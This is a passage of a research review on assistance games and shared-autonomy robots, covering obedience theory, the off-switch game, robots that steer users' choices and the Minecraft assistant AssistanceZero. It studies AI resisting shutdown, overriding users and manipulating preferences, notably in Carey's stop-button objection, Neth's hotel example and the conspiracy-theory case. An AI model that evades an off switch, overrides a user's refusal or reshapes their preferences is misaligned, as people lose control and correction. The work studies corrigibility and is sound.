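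A high sense of agency doesn't prove that a person has any control. Nakashima and Kumada (2022), in *Task-irrelevant object response to action enhances the sense of agency*, had people press a key to stop a moving circle near a goal. In 86% of trials, the circle stopped automatically whatever they did, and they knew that such trials existed. They still felt more in control of the stopping when the circle flashed as they pressed the key. A designer could therefore raise agency scores somewhat by adding a similar flash, without giving users more control.

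### Why someone might turn down good help

There are four possible reasons why people want less help than would serve them best. They may value control for itself, the machine may be optimizing for an objective that isn't theirs, they may not have used it for long enough, or they may have stopped trusting it after seeing it fail. Each would call for a different remedy, and the existing data only partly distinguish them.

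The best evidence that people value control for itself comes from the uninjured participants in Gopinath's study who asked for less help and then did worse. In exit interviews, Kim's participants also said they found it satisfying to be in charge when they controlled the arm manually. But Collier's participants chose almost complete automation more often than none, which is hard to reconcile with a strong preference for control.

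Yang, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *Preserving Sense of Agency*, give a reason to think that people care more about who directs the machine than about steering it. They described four household robots to 21 people, who rated how much agency they would feel with each on a five-point scale. Yang and colleagues then fitted a statistical model to the ratings, which gives these predictions:

| | The user directs the robot | Someone else directs the robot |
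|---|---|---|
| A person steers it | 3.4 (the user steers) | 1.4 (a remote operator steers) |
| It acts by itself | 2.5 (the user has taught it) | 1.5 (the manufacturer has programmed it) |

Autonomous robots scored about 0.9 points lower than robots steered by the user, but no lower than robots steered by a stranger. Among autonomous robots, one that had learned from its user scored a full point higher than one that followed the manufacturer's program. Participants' preferences also changed with the stakes. For watering plants and bringing in the mail, they mostly favored the two autonomous robots and tended to rank the one they would steer near the bottom. For preparing a snack for a child with allergies or fetching medication after surgery, they overwhelmingly wanted to steer. This suggests that they didn't value steering for its own sake. The participants were young, mostly female volunteers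 imagining robots they had never used, so their answers are better evidence of what people expect to want than of what they would choose after using one for a month.

The high ratings for a robot taught by its user fit the idea that people object to someone else's objective. So do the man who wanted the feeding robot to decide everything except its speed and the participant in Javdani's grasping study who pushed against an arm that was heading for the right object. In Collier's study, the robot's goal was always the right object and people still felt less agency, so a wrong choice of object can't explain the drop. They may have disliked the straight-line route, which the robot chose, since one of the statements on which ratings fell was that the arm had moved just as the person wanted.

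When a user wants less help, it is difficult to tell whether the robot has the wrong objective or the user likes control, because a person who enjoys steering has an objective that includes steering. Gopinath and colleagues treat control as part of what the user wants. They leave the user's cost function undefined and let the user tune the robot arm, assuming that the settings people choose will reflect their comfort and independence. That may be a good way to build an arm, but it can't show why someone asked for less help. An experimenter could learn more by having the robot reproduce a person's own best reach. If the person still wanted to steer, it could not be because they disliked the route, since they had already chosen it.

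When people try a new robot for only an hour, unfamiliarity may explain their preferences. Kim's study offers some evidence against this, because after three weeks the autonomous group was no more satisfied than the manual group. However, Kim and colleagues measured satisfaction only once, and three short sessions provide only modest practice. Practice can also change how much help a person needs. Kim's manual group closed most of the gap in speed, and Gopinath's uninjured participants may have reduced the help in their second task because they had become better at steering or wanted to find out whether they had.

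Distrust after errors can't explain the falling agency scores in Collier's study, where the robot never headed for the wrong object. It fits Kim's results better. In the autonomous group, people who needed more clicks were much less satisfied (r = −0.9), while in the manual group the link was weak (r = −0.3). Kim and colleagues infer that people forgive their own poor performance more readily than a machine's. The people for whom the autonomous arm worked best were about as satisfied as the manual users, so a more reliable arm might have removed the difference. Kim, in *Lessons Learned from A Three-Week Long User Study with post-SCI Patients*, also suggests that the autonomous interface was slower and less convenient than its users had expected. With ten people in two groups, one or two unhappy participants could produce a correlation of any size.

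Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested the effect of errors by making the feeding robot fail on purpose, for instance by missing the food and then succeeding on the next try. Ratings tended to be lower after errors, but not significantly. Participants said that, in exchange for more autonomy, they would accept the robot failing to pick up the food about 30% of the time and failing to bring it to their mouth about 25% of the time, on average. HERB's users were much less forgiving after its aggressive mode had gone for the wrong object. People only had to wait briefly when the feeding robot failed, while HERB's users had to pull the arm back themselves. One man who ate with the feeding robot said he would rather it did most things autonomously, and that it could ask him what to do next if it failed to pick up a piece of food.

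## When overriding the user pays: obedience theory and a robot that steers people

Gopinath's uninjured participants asked for less help in their second task and then did worse, so an arm that ignored the request might have improved their results. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) worked out when a robot gains by disobeying the person it helps. In their analysis, it can gain, on average, whenever that person makes mistakes, provided it has a correct model of the person. Much of the paper is about what happens when that model is wrong.

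### What blind obedience gives up

In the model, a person gives the robot an order at each step, and the robot either carries it out or does something else. This is a kind of assistance game, so both have the same goal, but only the person knows what it is. Every action has a set of features, such as the temperature and sweetness of a drink, and the reward is a weighted sum of those features. The weights never change, and the robot has to infer them from the orders. For most of the analysis, one choice has no effect on the next.

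Milli and colleagues follow two quantities:

obedience = probability that the robot carries out the latest order

autonomy advantage = expected reward of the robot's action − expected reward of the order

A blindly obedient robot has an obedience of 1 and an autonomy advantage of 0, so a robot can have a positive advantage only if it sometimes disobeys.

Their main theorem is that a robot's autonomy advantage is never negative if it uses Bayes' rule on all the orders so far and then takes the action with the highest expected reward. Carrying out the order is one of the actions the robot can choose, so the best available action can't be worse on average than the order. The two are equal at every step only if the best action is always the order, and Milli and colleagues show that this happens exactly when the person never errs. The theorem is about averages, so the robot will still override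 some correct orders.

Suppose a person asks a robot for a drink several times a day. They always want the same one, either the water in cup A or the coffee in cup B, and their orders name the right cup 80% of the time. An order for A is four times as likely when they want A as when they want B (0.8 against 0.2), so each order for A multiplies the odds that they want A by 4. Each order for B divides those odds by 4. If the robot starts from even odds and hears four orders for A and then one for B, the odds are 4⁴ / 4, or 64 to 1, in favor of A. The robot should disobey the latest order and bring the water, because there is a 98.5% chance that the person wants it.

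The next table averages over all the sequences of orders such a person might give.

| Orders so far | Obedient robot is right | Inferring robot is right | Inferring robot obeys the latest order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% | 100% |
| 3 | 80% | 90% | 84% |
| 5 | 80% | 94% | 81% |
| Very many | 80% | Almost 100% | 80% |

After many orders, the robot obeys only when the order is right. Milli and colleagues prove this for any robot whose estimate of the weights eventually becomes correct. They also show that a robot can eventually gain more by disobeying a less reliable person, but the gain takes longer. If only 60% of orders were right, the inferring robot would be right 68% of the time after five orders. That is 8 percentage points better than obedience, compared with a gain of 14 points for the more reliable person. The gain would eventually reach 40 points for the less reliable person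 and 20 for the more reliable one.

Now suppose the person gives four orders for A, decides they would rather have coffee from now on, and orders B. The robot has received the same five orders as before and ignores the last one again, but this time it is wrong. Four orders for B only bring the odds back to even, so the robot needs a fifth before it switches. Five orders are enough if all of them are correct, but since one in five is wrong, it would take about eight on average. With a longer history, the robot would be much slower to switch. After a hundred orders, 80 of them for A, it would need about a hundred more.

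The robot fails here because its model assumes the person's preference never changes. If the model allowed a 5% chance that the preference flips between one order and the next, the robot would still ignore a single order for B after four for A, but it would switch to B after a second. However, two mistaken orders in a row would also mislead it.

### Wrong features and wrong ideas of reliability

A robot can also misjudge how reliable the person is and so give their orders too much or too little weight relative to its prior.

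Milli and colleagues show that a simpler robot avoids this problem. It has no prior and uses maximum likelihood, picking the weights that make the orders it has heard most probable. If it assumes the person is twice as erratic as they are, it doubles all its estimated weights, which leaves the ranking of the actions unchanged. If any robot that infers weights would obey the first order, this one does too. Full Bayesian inference is optimal when the model is right, but maximum likelihood makes the robot more obedient at the beginning and less sensitive to misjudging how erratic the person is. This holds only if people's errors are random in the way the model assumes. A joystick that always pulls to the right would violate that assumption.

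Missing features do more damage. A robot might know only how sweet each of three drinks is, when the person orders the medium-sweet one because it is the only hot one. No weight on sweetness can make that drink score higher than both the sweetest and the least sweet, so the robot will never bring it, however often the person asks.

In simulations with ten actions and ten relevant features, robots that lacked some of the features obeyed less than they should have and could do worse than a blindly obedient robot. Robots with extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than necessary but still did better than a blindly obedient robot. Milli and colleagues therefore advise designers to risk including too many features rather than too few.

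They also propose a way for a robot to detect missing features. The robot first obeys a fixed number of orders. For each one, it estimates the weights from that order alone and checks whether those weights would lead to the ordered action. With the right features, they nearly always should. If they often don't, as with the middle drink, the robot keeps obeying from then on. With a trial period of ten orders, this robot did better than one without the test when features were missing, and just as well when they weren't.

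The test would not catch the change from water to coffee, because every order for B makes sense by itself. The robot would pass the test and go on overriding the person. Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but that for now they should err on the side of obedience.

### Why an uncertain robot would leave its off switch alone

Unlike an order, an off switch only lets a person stop a robot. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) ask whether a robot would have any reason to leave the switch working. Their robot can act at once, which is worth U to the person, or turn itself off, which is worth 0. It can also announce the action and wait, so the person can switch it off. Its goal is to do what is best for the person, but it is uncertain about U.

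If the person knows U and is perfectly rational, they allow the action when U is positive and stop it when U is negative. Waiting is therefore worth

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

The right-hand side is the best the robot can do without asking. The left-hand side is strictly larger whenever the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative. A robot that is unsure of the person's preferences therefore has a reason to defer, because the person will stop bad actions and allow good ones. This holds only if the robot treats the person's decision as evidence about U. If it regarded being switched off as a random event, it would gain nothing by waiting.

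*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) points out that the model covers any situation where a machine can defer a decision to a person. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) uses computer scientist Stuart Russell's example of an assistant considering booking an expensive hotel for its user. In the first row below, the assistant thinks the booking is equally likely to have any value between −40 and 60. Booking without asking is worth 10 on average. If the assistant asks, the user has a 60% chance of approving, and an approved booking is worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 18.

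| Believed value of booking | Book without asking | Ask a user who never errs | Share of wrong answers above which asking is worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to 60 | 10 | 18 | 31% |
| −10 to 90 | 40 | 40.5 | 1.2% |
| 10 to 90 | 50 | 50 | 0% |

The more confident the assistant is that the user will like the hotel, the less it gains by asking, and the rarer the user's wrong answers must be for asking to be worthwhile. In the last row, the assistant is certain, so even a tiny chance of a wrong answer is a reason not to ask.

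Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a general condition for a person who sometimes errs, mostly when little is at stake. If the robot's belief about U is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², then

advantage of waiting = σ² × s − |μ| × c

Here s is the average rate at which the person's chance of approving rises with the action's value, and c is the probability that the person overrules the robot's best guess. Greater uncertainty favors waiting, and so does a person who responds to what is at stake. A high chance of being overruled counts against waiting when the robot strongly favors one choice. Their example of when not to defer is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car's task is clear, and the toddler couldn't judge whether to stop it.

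Making a robot extremely uncertain about a person's preferences can encourage it to defer, but with too little information about those preferences, it can't identify which actions are worth proposing. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, raising the uncertainty above its correct level made the robot more likely to defer but less useful, and the loss in usefulness grew with the number of actions it could choose from.

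### Carey's objection: the robot that is wrong about its own uncertainty

People want an off switch mainly for the cases in which something has gone wrong, possibly including the robot's model of what they want. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, argues that uncertainty gives no protection in exactly those cases. (CIRL is cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the original name for assistance games.)

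In his example, a risky action is worth 2 to half of all users and −50 to the other half, while a safe action is worth 1 to everyone. The robot doesn't know which kind of user it has. In one robot out of ten, a programmer has put the wrong sign in the reward function, so the robot counts the loss of 50 as a gain of 54. That robot is still uncertain about the user, but it takes the risky action whatever the user orders, because it calculates that both kinds of user benefit.

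In 5% of cases, a faulty robot meets a user it will harm, which lowers the average payoff by 2.5. Since no outcome is worth more than 2, the average payoff is negative whatever the user does. Adding a stop button doesn't change this if the robot can ignore it. If the robot must obey the button, the user can order the safe action and stop any robot that disobeys the order, which gives an average payoff of 0.9.

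But a robot that knows about the button may find a way to avoid it. Carey considers rewarding the robot for shutting down, but then a robot that is working properly shuts down too and does nothing useful. He also considers giving it exactly the reward it would have received by continuing. This works if avoiding the button would reduce the robot's reward, but fails if avoiding it would increase the reward even slightly, for instance by letting the robot use the button's parts for another purpose.

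Carey notes that a wrong prior causes the same trouble as a wrong sign. In the cup example, if the robot starts with odds of a million to one that the person wants A, the person must order B ten times to outweigh them. If the robot gives B a probability of zero, no number of orders will be enough, because Bayes' rule multiplies by that zero every time.

None of this refutes the off-switch theorem, which assumes that the robot's beliefs are sound, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had named wrong models as a subject for later work. The disagreement is over how much protection a theorem with that assumption provides. Milli and colleagues propose a trial period, which is a partial answer because it lets a robot discover some of its own errors. Carey replies with the example of a robot that can't tell a good action from a bad one and gives both the same label. Whenever the person orders the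 good action, the order matches the robot's prediction perfectly, so the robot passes the trial and performs the bad action from then on.

Neth strengthens the objection by showing that it holds even without a programming error. The assistant in the second row of the hotel table reasons correctly, but if it thinks there is a 2% chance that the user's answer will be misleading, it books without asking. People mishear, lie and deceive themselves often enough to make 2% plausible. Even if the assistant asked and then decided for itself, it would overrule a "no" because it would still believe that the booking was worth making.

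Milli and colleagues recommend that, in the long run, an assistant should overrule people whose answers are unreliable. Neth accepts this for an assistant with a sensible prior over human preferences. But he argues that the right prior is presumably as hard to specify as the preferences themselves, and the off-switch game was meant to spare designers from having to specify those correctly.

Deference can also fail because the user and the assistant know different things. In an example from *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024), an assistant has code for deleting files. Only the user knows which of two operating systems the computer runs, and only the assistant knows which system the code was written for.

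| | Code for the old system | Code for the new system |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs the old system | +3 | −5 (crash) |
| Computer runs the new system | −1 | +5 |

All four cases are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0. If the assistant always asks, the user does best by approving only on the new system, for an average of 1. The average rises to 7/4 if the assistant asks only about new code and runs old code without asking, since old code can at worst fail harmlessly. So even a perfectly rational user can be better off with an assistant that sometimes acts without permission.

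They would do better still if the assistant told the user which code it had, because the user could then approve only matching code, for an average of 2. Garber and colleagues prove that if the assistant can pass on everything it has observed, the user can safely make every decision. However, giving the user only somewhat more information, or letting the two exchange only a limited message, can backfire by making the best assistant defer less often.

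Another response is to stop relying on uncertainty alone. Carey recommends a small shutdown module, simple enough for engineers to verify, that overrides the rest of the system even if the prior and the reward are wrong. He thinks such a system could be built within the assistance-game framework, provided the robot has no reason to remove the module. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) takes a related approach, proving that a small set of separate utilities is enough to keep an assistant correctable in a version of Garber and colleagues' game. It defines a working off switch as one that turns the assistant off when the assistant waits and the person presses it. A designer still has to get those utilities right, but that may be easier than getting all human preferences right.

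Some shared-autonomy devices already have this kind of safeguard. Collier's robot arm stopped whenever the user let go of the joystick, regardless of the system's estimate of the user's goal.

### A robot that tries to change the user's mind

When a robot has a better plan than the user, it can override them, give in or try to change their mind. Javdani's robot assumes the user has chosen well and always helps with whatever goal it infers. But a user may choose a grasp that will slip, or stack something heavy on something fragile. In *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy*, Nikolaidis, Zhu and colleagues (2017) built a robot that pushes for the better goal when it predicts the user will switch to it, and otherwise gives in.

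Their model describes each user by a single number, adaptability, which is the probability that a user who notices the robot heading for a different goal will switch to that goal at the next step. The model assumes that users judge the robot's goal only from its most recent movements, and in this experiment only from the last one.

The robot doesn't know the user's goal or adaptability, so it keeps a joint belief about them. Suppose it gives equal weight to adaptabilities of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, for an average of 0.5. If it moves right while the user keeps pushing left, and both motions are unmistakable, Bayes' rule lowers the average to 0.25. A second refusal lowers it to 0.17. Each refusal therefore reduces the benefit the robot expects from insisting.

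The joystick in this system only gives the robot information, and the robot makes every movement. A robot rewarded only for reaching the better goal would therefore ignore the user. To prevent this, Nikolaidis and colleagues penalize the robot for each step on which it appears to be pursuing a different goal from the user's. The reward was 11 for the better goal and 10 for the other, and the penalty was 0.32 per step, so the better goal's extra reward offset about three steps of disagreement.

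In simulations, the robot sometimes took even a completely stubborn user to its own preferred goal. This happened when the user began by steering straight ahead, which could lead to either goal. By the time the robot inferred that the user was stubborn, it was already close to the goal it favored, so it continued there.

In the experiment, 51 participants used a joystick to guide a robot arm in clearing two bottles off a table. Each participant said which bottle they wanted to remove first, and the experimenters then designated the other one as better, to represent situations where, for example, the chosen bottle is too heavy. Each participant did the task three times with one of three robots. The first always went for the designated bottle, the second always followed the user, and the third used the adaptability model.

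With the adaptive robot, 12 of 16 people switched to the designated bottle at least once, and 9 were steering toward it in the final trial. With the robot that followed the user, only 2 of 17 changed their choice. All but one of those who switched gave reasons related to what the robot had done. Because more people switched, the adaptive robot scored significantly higher than the one that followed the user (p = 0.001), though it scored lower than the one that always went for the designated bottle.

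Participants rated their trust in the adaptive robot at 3.94 out of 5 on average, significantly higher than for the robot that ignored them (p = 0.010) and not significantly different from the robot that followed them. Nikolaidis, Hsu and Srinivasa (2017), in *Human-robot mutual adaptation in collaborative tasks*, report a similar pattern in tasks where the person and the robot both do physical work. Their adaptive robot made teams more effective than a robot that only adapted to the person, and it kept the person's trust.

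The bottle study shows clearly that a robot can lead people away from a choice they have just stated. It is much weaker evidence that this helped them, because the performance score depended entirely on which bottle the experimenters labeled "better". The two bottles stood in symmetrical positions, and the experimenters gave that label to the one the participant hadn't picked. If they had given it to the one each participant chose, the robot that followed the user would have scored best.

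The trust results have weaknesses too. Each group had only 16 or 17 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a real difference in trust between the adaptive robot and the obedient one. The experimenters also warned users of those two robots that the robot might not follow their inputs, but apparently did not warn users of the robot that never followed them. Some of that robot's low rating may therefore reflect surprise.

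### Does a changed preference count as endorsement?

The people who switched steered toward the designated bottle, so in one sense they chose it. They may have decided that the robot knew something they didn't, or they may have grown tired of pushing against it. In the adaptability model, both count as a user changing goals. Only the first looks much like endorsement, and even in that case the robot caused the change.

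Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, extend the usual mathematical model of decisions so that the person's reward function can change over time and the machine's actions can change it. Measuring success then requires choosing which of the person's preferences to use. They compare eight ways of choosing, and five of them lead to these verdicts on the bottle experiment.

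| Preferences that count | Should the robot press for the other bottle? | Problem identified by Carroll and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Those the person had at the start | No | Can lock people into preferences they would have outgrown |
| Those they have at each moment | Yes, if later satisfaction outweighs the early struggle | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Those they have at the end | Yes, if they come round | Ignores any earlier objection to being influenced |
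| Those they would have had without the machine | Probably not, as 15 of 17 kept their choice when the robot followed them | Rules out helping people to improve on that |
| All of them | Only if every version of the person does at least as well as with a machine that does nothing | Often permits only doing nothing |

Carroll and colleagues show that scoring each action by the user's preferences at that moment can reward an AI for changing those preferences. In their example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, so showing him the first one scores −100. Seeing it makes him enjoy them, so each later one scores +100. Over three or more steps, the highest-scoring policy is to convert him. Scoring by his final preferences is worse, because it ignores his original objection.

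Sticking to a person's initial preferences doesn't always prevent influence either. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that followed his original ambition would push him into that life and keep him there.

The last row of the table is Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, unambiguous desirability. In the bottle case, the result depends on what "doing nothing" means. If it means the arm stays still and the table stays cluttered, removing either bottle first is an improvement by anyone's standards, and the robot may push the person toward the one it favors. If it means following the joystick, the person's original preference rules out that influence. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that this baseline can be hard to define.

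They also point out that the mathematics may not be able to distinguish good influence from bad. Suppose the robot steers people away from a bottle that is too heavy for it, or toward one whose manufacturer has paid for the promotion. The rewards and probabilities could be identical, but most people would accept the first and object to the second. The two cases differ in the reason for the influence, which the model leaves out. The model also has no direct way to express whether and how people want to be influenced, and Carroll and colleagues suggest adding one. A user who had said beforehand "insist if I'm about to drop something" would have endorsed the robot's pressure in a way that none of the participants had.

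*Constructive Alignment* goes further in accepting influence, because any system people use regularly will shape what they want, and schools and public health campaigns do so deliberately. It asks that the person endorse the changes on reflection, that the changes rest on sound information, and that limits guard against manipulation. It also separates preferences into layers, from momentary wants and practical goals to identity and values. This makes the bottle experiment look more benign, because a person who cares mainly about clearing the table has changed only how they reach that goal. Overriding someone who wants to steer because they value independence would affect a deeper layer.

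The experiment does less well at giving users sound information. The robot could communicate only by moving the arm, so users never learned what was supposed to be wrong with their first choice. If it had said "that bottle is too heavy for my grip," they could have judged that reason and refused if they disagreed.

Asking people afterwards may not settle the matter. *Constructive Alignment* cites research showing that people often value an option more after choosing it, especially if their original preference was weak. A preference between two similar bottles is presumably very weak, so someone who gave in to the robot might sincerely report preferring the bottle they ended up with.

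Unchanged trust also doesn't show that a machine had no influence on people's decisions. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), participants ranked a set of options and received advice from an AI system. When the system fitted its argument to their circumstances, they revised their rankings more often and moved closer to the system's own. But their confidence, their endorsement of the recommendation and their opinion of the system did not change significantly. People may therefore have given the adaptive robot a good trust rating because they didn't much notice or mind being steered. Nikolaidis and colleagues could have learned more by telling participants afterwards which bottle the robot had been pushing for and why, and then letting them choose again with a robot that followed their lead.

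## Predicting the builder or complementing the builder: the Minecraft assistant

The theorems about obedience and off switches describe small games, and earlier experiments with assistance games had fewer than twenty possible goals. Laidlaw and colleagues built an assistance game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. Their assistant helps a person build a house in Minecraft, a video game about building with cube-shaped blocks, and only the person can see what the house should look like. They compared an assistant that plans for the hidden goal with assistants that imitate people, so the experiment tests fairly directly whether an assistant should do what its user would do next.

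### A house that only one player can see

The game takes place on a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 locations, each holding air or one of nine kinds of block. At each step, the person and the assistant can move, place a block, break a block or do nothing. This gives over 20,000 possible actions, though most are out of reach or impossible at any given moment. Both players have unlimited blocks, so the assistant can't help just by fetching materials.

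The human-designed houses come from *CraftAssist* (Gray, Srinet and colleagues, 2019), which released recordings of people building 2,586 houses in Minecraft. Laidlaw and colleagues scaled many of these down to fit the grid and set some aside for testing. Because the houses have regular walls and roofs, a few blocks can reveal a good deal about the rest. Some jobs, such as digging the foundation, require little knowledge of the plan, while adding the final decorations requires a lot.

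The person and the assistant control separate characters, so the game always carries out the person's actions without arbitration. The assistant defers by leaving a block for the person to place, and it interferes mainly by placing or breaking the wrong blocks.

Both players earn +1 when either of them places or breaks a block correctly, and −1 when either does so incorrectly. They therefore earn the same total for a finished house whoever builds it. The assistant gains from helping only because the points come sooner. In training, each step of delay reduced a reward by 5%, so a point earned 20 steps later was worth 0.36. The reward doesn't count the person's effort or any pleasure they take in building.

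### When a guess is worth a block

Suppose the assistant believes with probability p that a block belongs in a certain place. If it looks only one step ahead, placing the block has an expected reward of

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−1) = 2p − 1

This is positive only when p is above 50%. The threshold is lower when the assistant is sure that a block belongs there but unsure which kind, because the wrong kind in the right place scores 0 instead of −1.

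Planning further ahead can make a less likely guess worthwhile. Suppose the assistant thinks there is a 40% chance that a wall needs one more row of ten blocks. Placing the first block by itself loses 0.2 points on average. But if the person immediately breaks a wrong block and leaves a right one alone, the assistant learns from one block whether the whole row belongs there. If it does, the assistant can add the other nine blocks for a total of 10 points. If it doesn't, the assistant loses a point and the person earns it back by breaking the block. Ignoring delays, the plan is worth 0.4 × 10 = 4 points on average. The person would eventually have earned the same points by building the row alone, so the benefit of the assistant's help is that the row is finished sooner.

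As with the two cups, a safe action can be better than a guess that is probably right. Placing a block that has a 60% chance of being right is worth only 0.2 on average, less than digging a foundation the assistant is nearly sure about.

### Searching with a predicted partner

Laidlaw and colleagues' algorithm, AssistanceZero, extends AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength at chess and Go. AlphaZero chooses moves by Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many possible continuations and favors the moves that lead to good results. The search requires the next state and the reward for each move. The Minecraft assistant can't compute either in advance, because the next state depends on what the person does and the reward depends on the house the person wants to build, which is hidden from the assistant.

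AssistanceZero therefore trains a neural network to predict both. From the history of the game, the network estimates which actions are promising for the assistant, how much reward is still to come, what the person will do next, and which kind of block belongs at each location. This last output is its estimate of the goal, and it consists of 11,000 probabilities, covering ten possibilities at each of 1,100 locations. They replace a list of every possible house, which would be too long to use.

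In each simulated continuation, the search picks an action for the assistant and samples an action for the person from the network's predictions. It then computes the resulting state and averages the reward over the predicted block types. Suppose the network gives a location a 70% chance of stone, 20% of wood and 10% of air. Placing stone there earns 1 if the location should be stone, 0 if wood and −1 if air, so its expected reward is 0.7 + 0 − 0.1 = 0.6. The network then makes new predictions from the extended history. Unlike hindsight optimization, the search can therefore account for what the person's reaction would reveal.

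During training, the assistant plays with a simulated builder. The network learns to predict the builder's actions and the house, and to choose the actions the search favors. It needs to remember earlier steps because the evidence about the house is spread over the whole game, and a version without memory gave no useful help. By the end of training, the network had learned most of what it could from the search, and the assistant did just as well when Laidlaw and colleagues switched the search off.

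### Why trial and error taught the assistant to do nothing

Laidlaw and colleagues first tried proximal policy optimization (PPO), a popular model-free method, which means it learns which actions tend to bring reward without using predictions of the goal or the other player to plan ahead. PPO easily learned to build a house when it could see the plan, but it learned to do almost nothing when the plan was hidden.

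At the start of training, nearly every block the assistant places or breaks is a mistake, so it mainly learns that building loses points. To discover that building can earn points, it would have to learn to infer the intended house and to act on that inference at the same time. The rewards give it little help with either, because they also depend on the simulated builder's actions and even a sensible guess is sometimes wrong. Fern and colleagues' assistant did nothing when the goal was too unclear to act on, whereas the assistant trained with PPO did nothing because it had never learned to reduce its uncertainty about the goal.

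Rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks, and giving it an extra training signal about which kinds of block to place, raised its share of the house to 7%. But rewarding it only for its own blocks abandons the assistance game. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that such an assistant could earn more reward by stopping the person from acting so that it can place the blocks itself.

The next table shows averages over 1,000 games on unfamiliar houses. The builder was a model trained to imitate people, and it rarely finished a house in the time available.

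| Assistant | House completed | Builder's place and break actions | Built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO | 71.6% | 203 | 0% |
| PPO with both changes | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

With AssistanceZero, the builder's own share of the house fell by a quarter, from 70.8% to about 53%, but the builder took only 21% fewer actions. Some of the difference may come from the builder correcting the assistant's mistakes.

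### Copying the builder and copying a helper

To compare planning with imitation, Laidlaw and colleagues built two more assistants in roughly the way companies build language models. In the first stage, pretraining, a network learns to predict what comes next in a large collection of human work. No such collection existed for this game, so they had the imitation-based builder play 10,000 games alone, deleted the house plans from the recordings, and trained a network to predict the builder's next action. They then used the network as an assistant that acts only when it is confident about what the builder will do, much as GitHub Copilot completes code.

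The assistant that copied its prediction of the person's next action built 2.3% of the house. If a person is laying a wall from left to right, their most likely next action is to place the next block to the right. An assistant that copies this prediction reaches for the same spot, so one of the two actions is wasted. If it gets there first, it saves the person one block. A good helper would start on the opposite wall. The predictor gives that action almost no probability because the person won't go there for some time, even though the house almost certainly has an opposite wall. A helper mainly needs to know how likely a block is to belong in the house, rather than how likely it is to come next.

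A predictor can still be useful where there is only one place to work, such as the end of a line of code. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) proposes completing only predictable text, without inferring the user's goal.

Laidlaw and colleagues then trained the predictor further on recordings of an experienced Minecraft player helping other people build. Language-model developers call this stage supervised fine-tuning. In the next table, the builder is a more capable model that both plans and imitates people.

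| Assistant | House completed | Builder's place and break actions | Built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Pretrained to predict the builder | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Fine-tuned to copy a human helper | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

The fine-tuned assistant copied a player who did share the work, so its failure needs a different explanation. It had only nine recorded games to learn from. AssistanceZero trained for about 8 million steps with a simulated builder, which was based on 18 recorded games, including those nine, so planning made much better use of scarce human data. But language-model developers have far more examples of good help, and the experiment doesn't show how well imitation would work with a comparable supply. It also omits reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which usually follows imitation and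 trains a model to give responses that human raters prefer. Laidlaw and colleagues considered RLHF unsuitable, partly because raters would struggle to say whether a single step left was better than a step up.

### Sixteen builders

Sixteen people then built houses with the assistants. Each received a different house from the test set and built it five times, once for practice and then once in each of four conditions: alone, with the fine-tuned assistant, with AssistanceZero, and with an experienced human player. The order of the conditions varied so that practice wouldn't favor any of them. Participants weren't told which assistant they had, and none of the assistants, including the human one, had seen the houses.

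With AssistanceZero, people placed and broke significantly fewer blocks than when they built alone (p < 0.05, one-sided). On a five-point scale, they rated its helpfulness at 3.1 on average, compared with 1.7 for the fine-tuned assistant and 4.0 for the human expert. They said the fine-tuned assistant wasn't helpful at all.

AssistanceZero impressed participants by learning from corrections. In one game, it built the stone walls one block too tall. When the person broke one of the extra blocks, the assistant broke the rest. It treated the correction as evidence about the whole wall, so the person didn't have to correct each block, as they would have with a system that only obeyed. In other games, it dug out a foundation after the person had marked the outline, and continued a roof while the person worked elsewhere.

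In Javdani's grasping study, people were faster with one kind of help but tended to prefer another. In the Minecraft study, the AI assistant that did more of the work also got the higher rating. One reason may be that participants could keep building while it worked, so they never had to resist it. But they rated how helpful each assistant was, and someone who enjoys building might find an assistant helpful and still prefer to build alone.

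### What the result depends on

An assistant trained with a simulated builder may fail with people who build differently. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight models of the builder. Two learned to build by pursuing reward, and one of these approximated the noisily rational user that the robot-arm systems assume. Both were far worse at predicting real people's actions than the models trained on recordings, and they built much too fast. After ten minutes alone, real people had completed 80% of the house and the noisily rational model 99%. Models that only imitated people built too slowly because small errors accumulated, and the one that best predicted people's actions had completed only 41%. A model that combined imitation with planning reached 75% and predicted people's actions nearly as well.

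These differences carried over to the assistants. Assistants trained with reward-driven builders did worst when paired with other models, and those trained with the combined models did best. The recordings came from only five people, so AssistanceZero's success with sixteen others is good evidence that the combined model was realistic enough for this game. It is weaker evidence that such a model would be realistic enough for tasks in which people's habits vary more.

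The goal was also unusually well defined. The experimenters chose the house, displayed it as a transparent blueprint and never changed it. If a builder decided halfway through that they wanted a bigger window, an assistant trained only on fixed goals might treat the change as a mistake, as Milli and colleagues' inferring robot would. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2025) presents a method that tracks a changing set of goals, written in ordinary language, during a conversation. In three text-based settings, the method matched people's preferences better than relying on the conversation alone.

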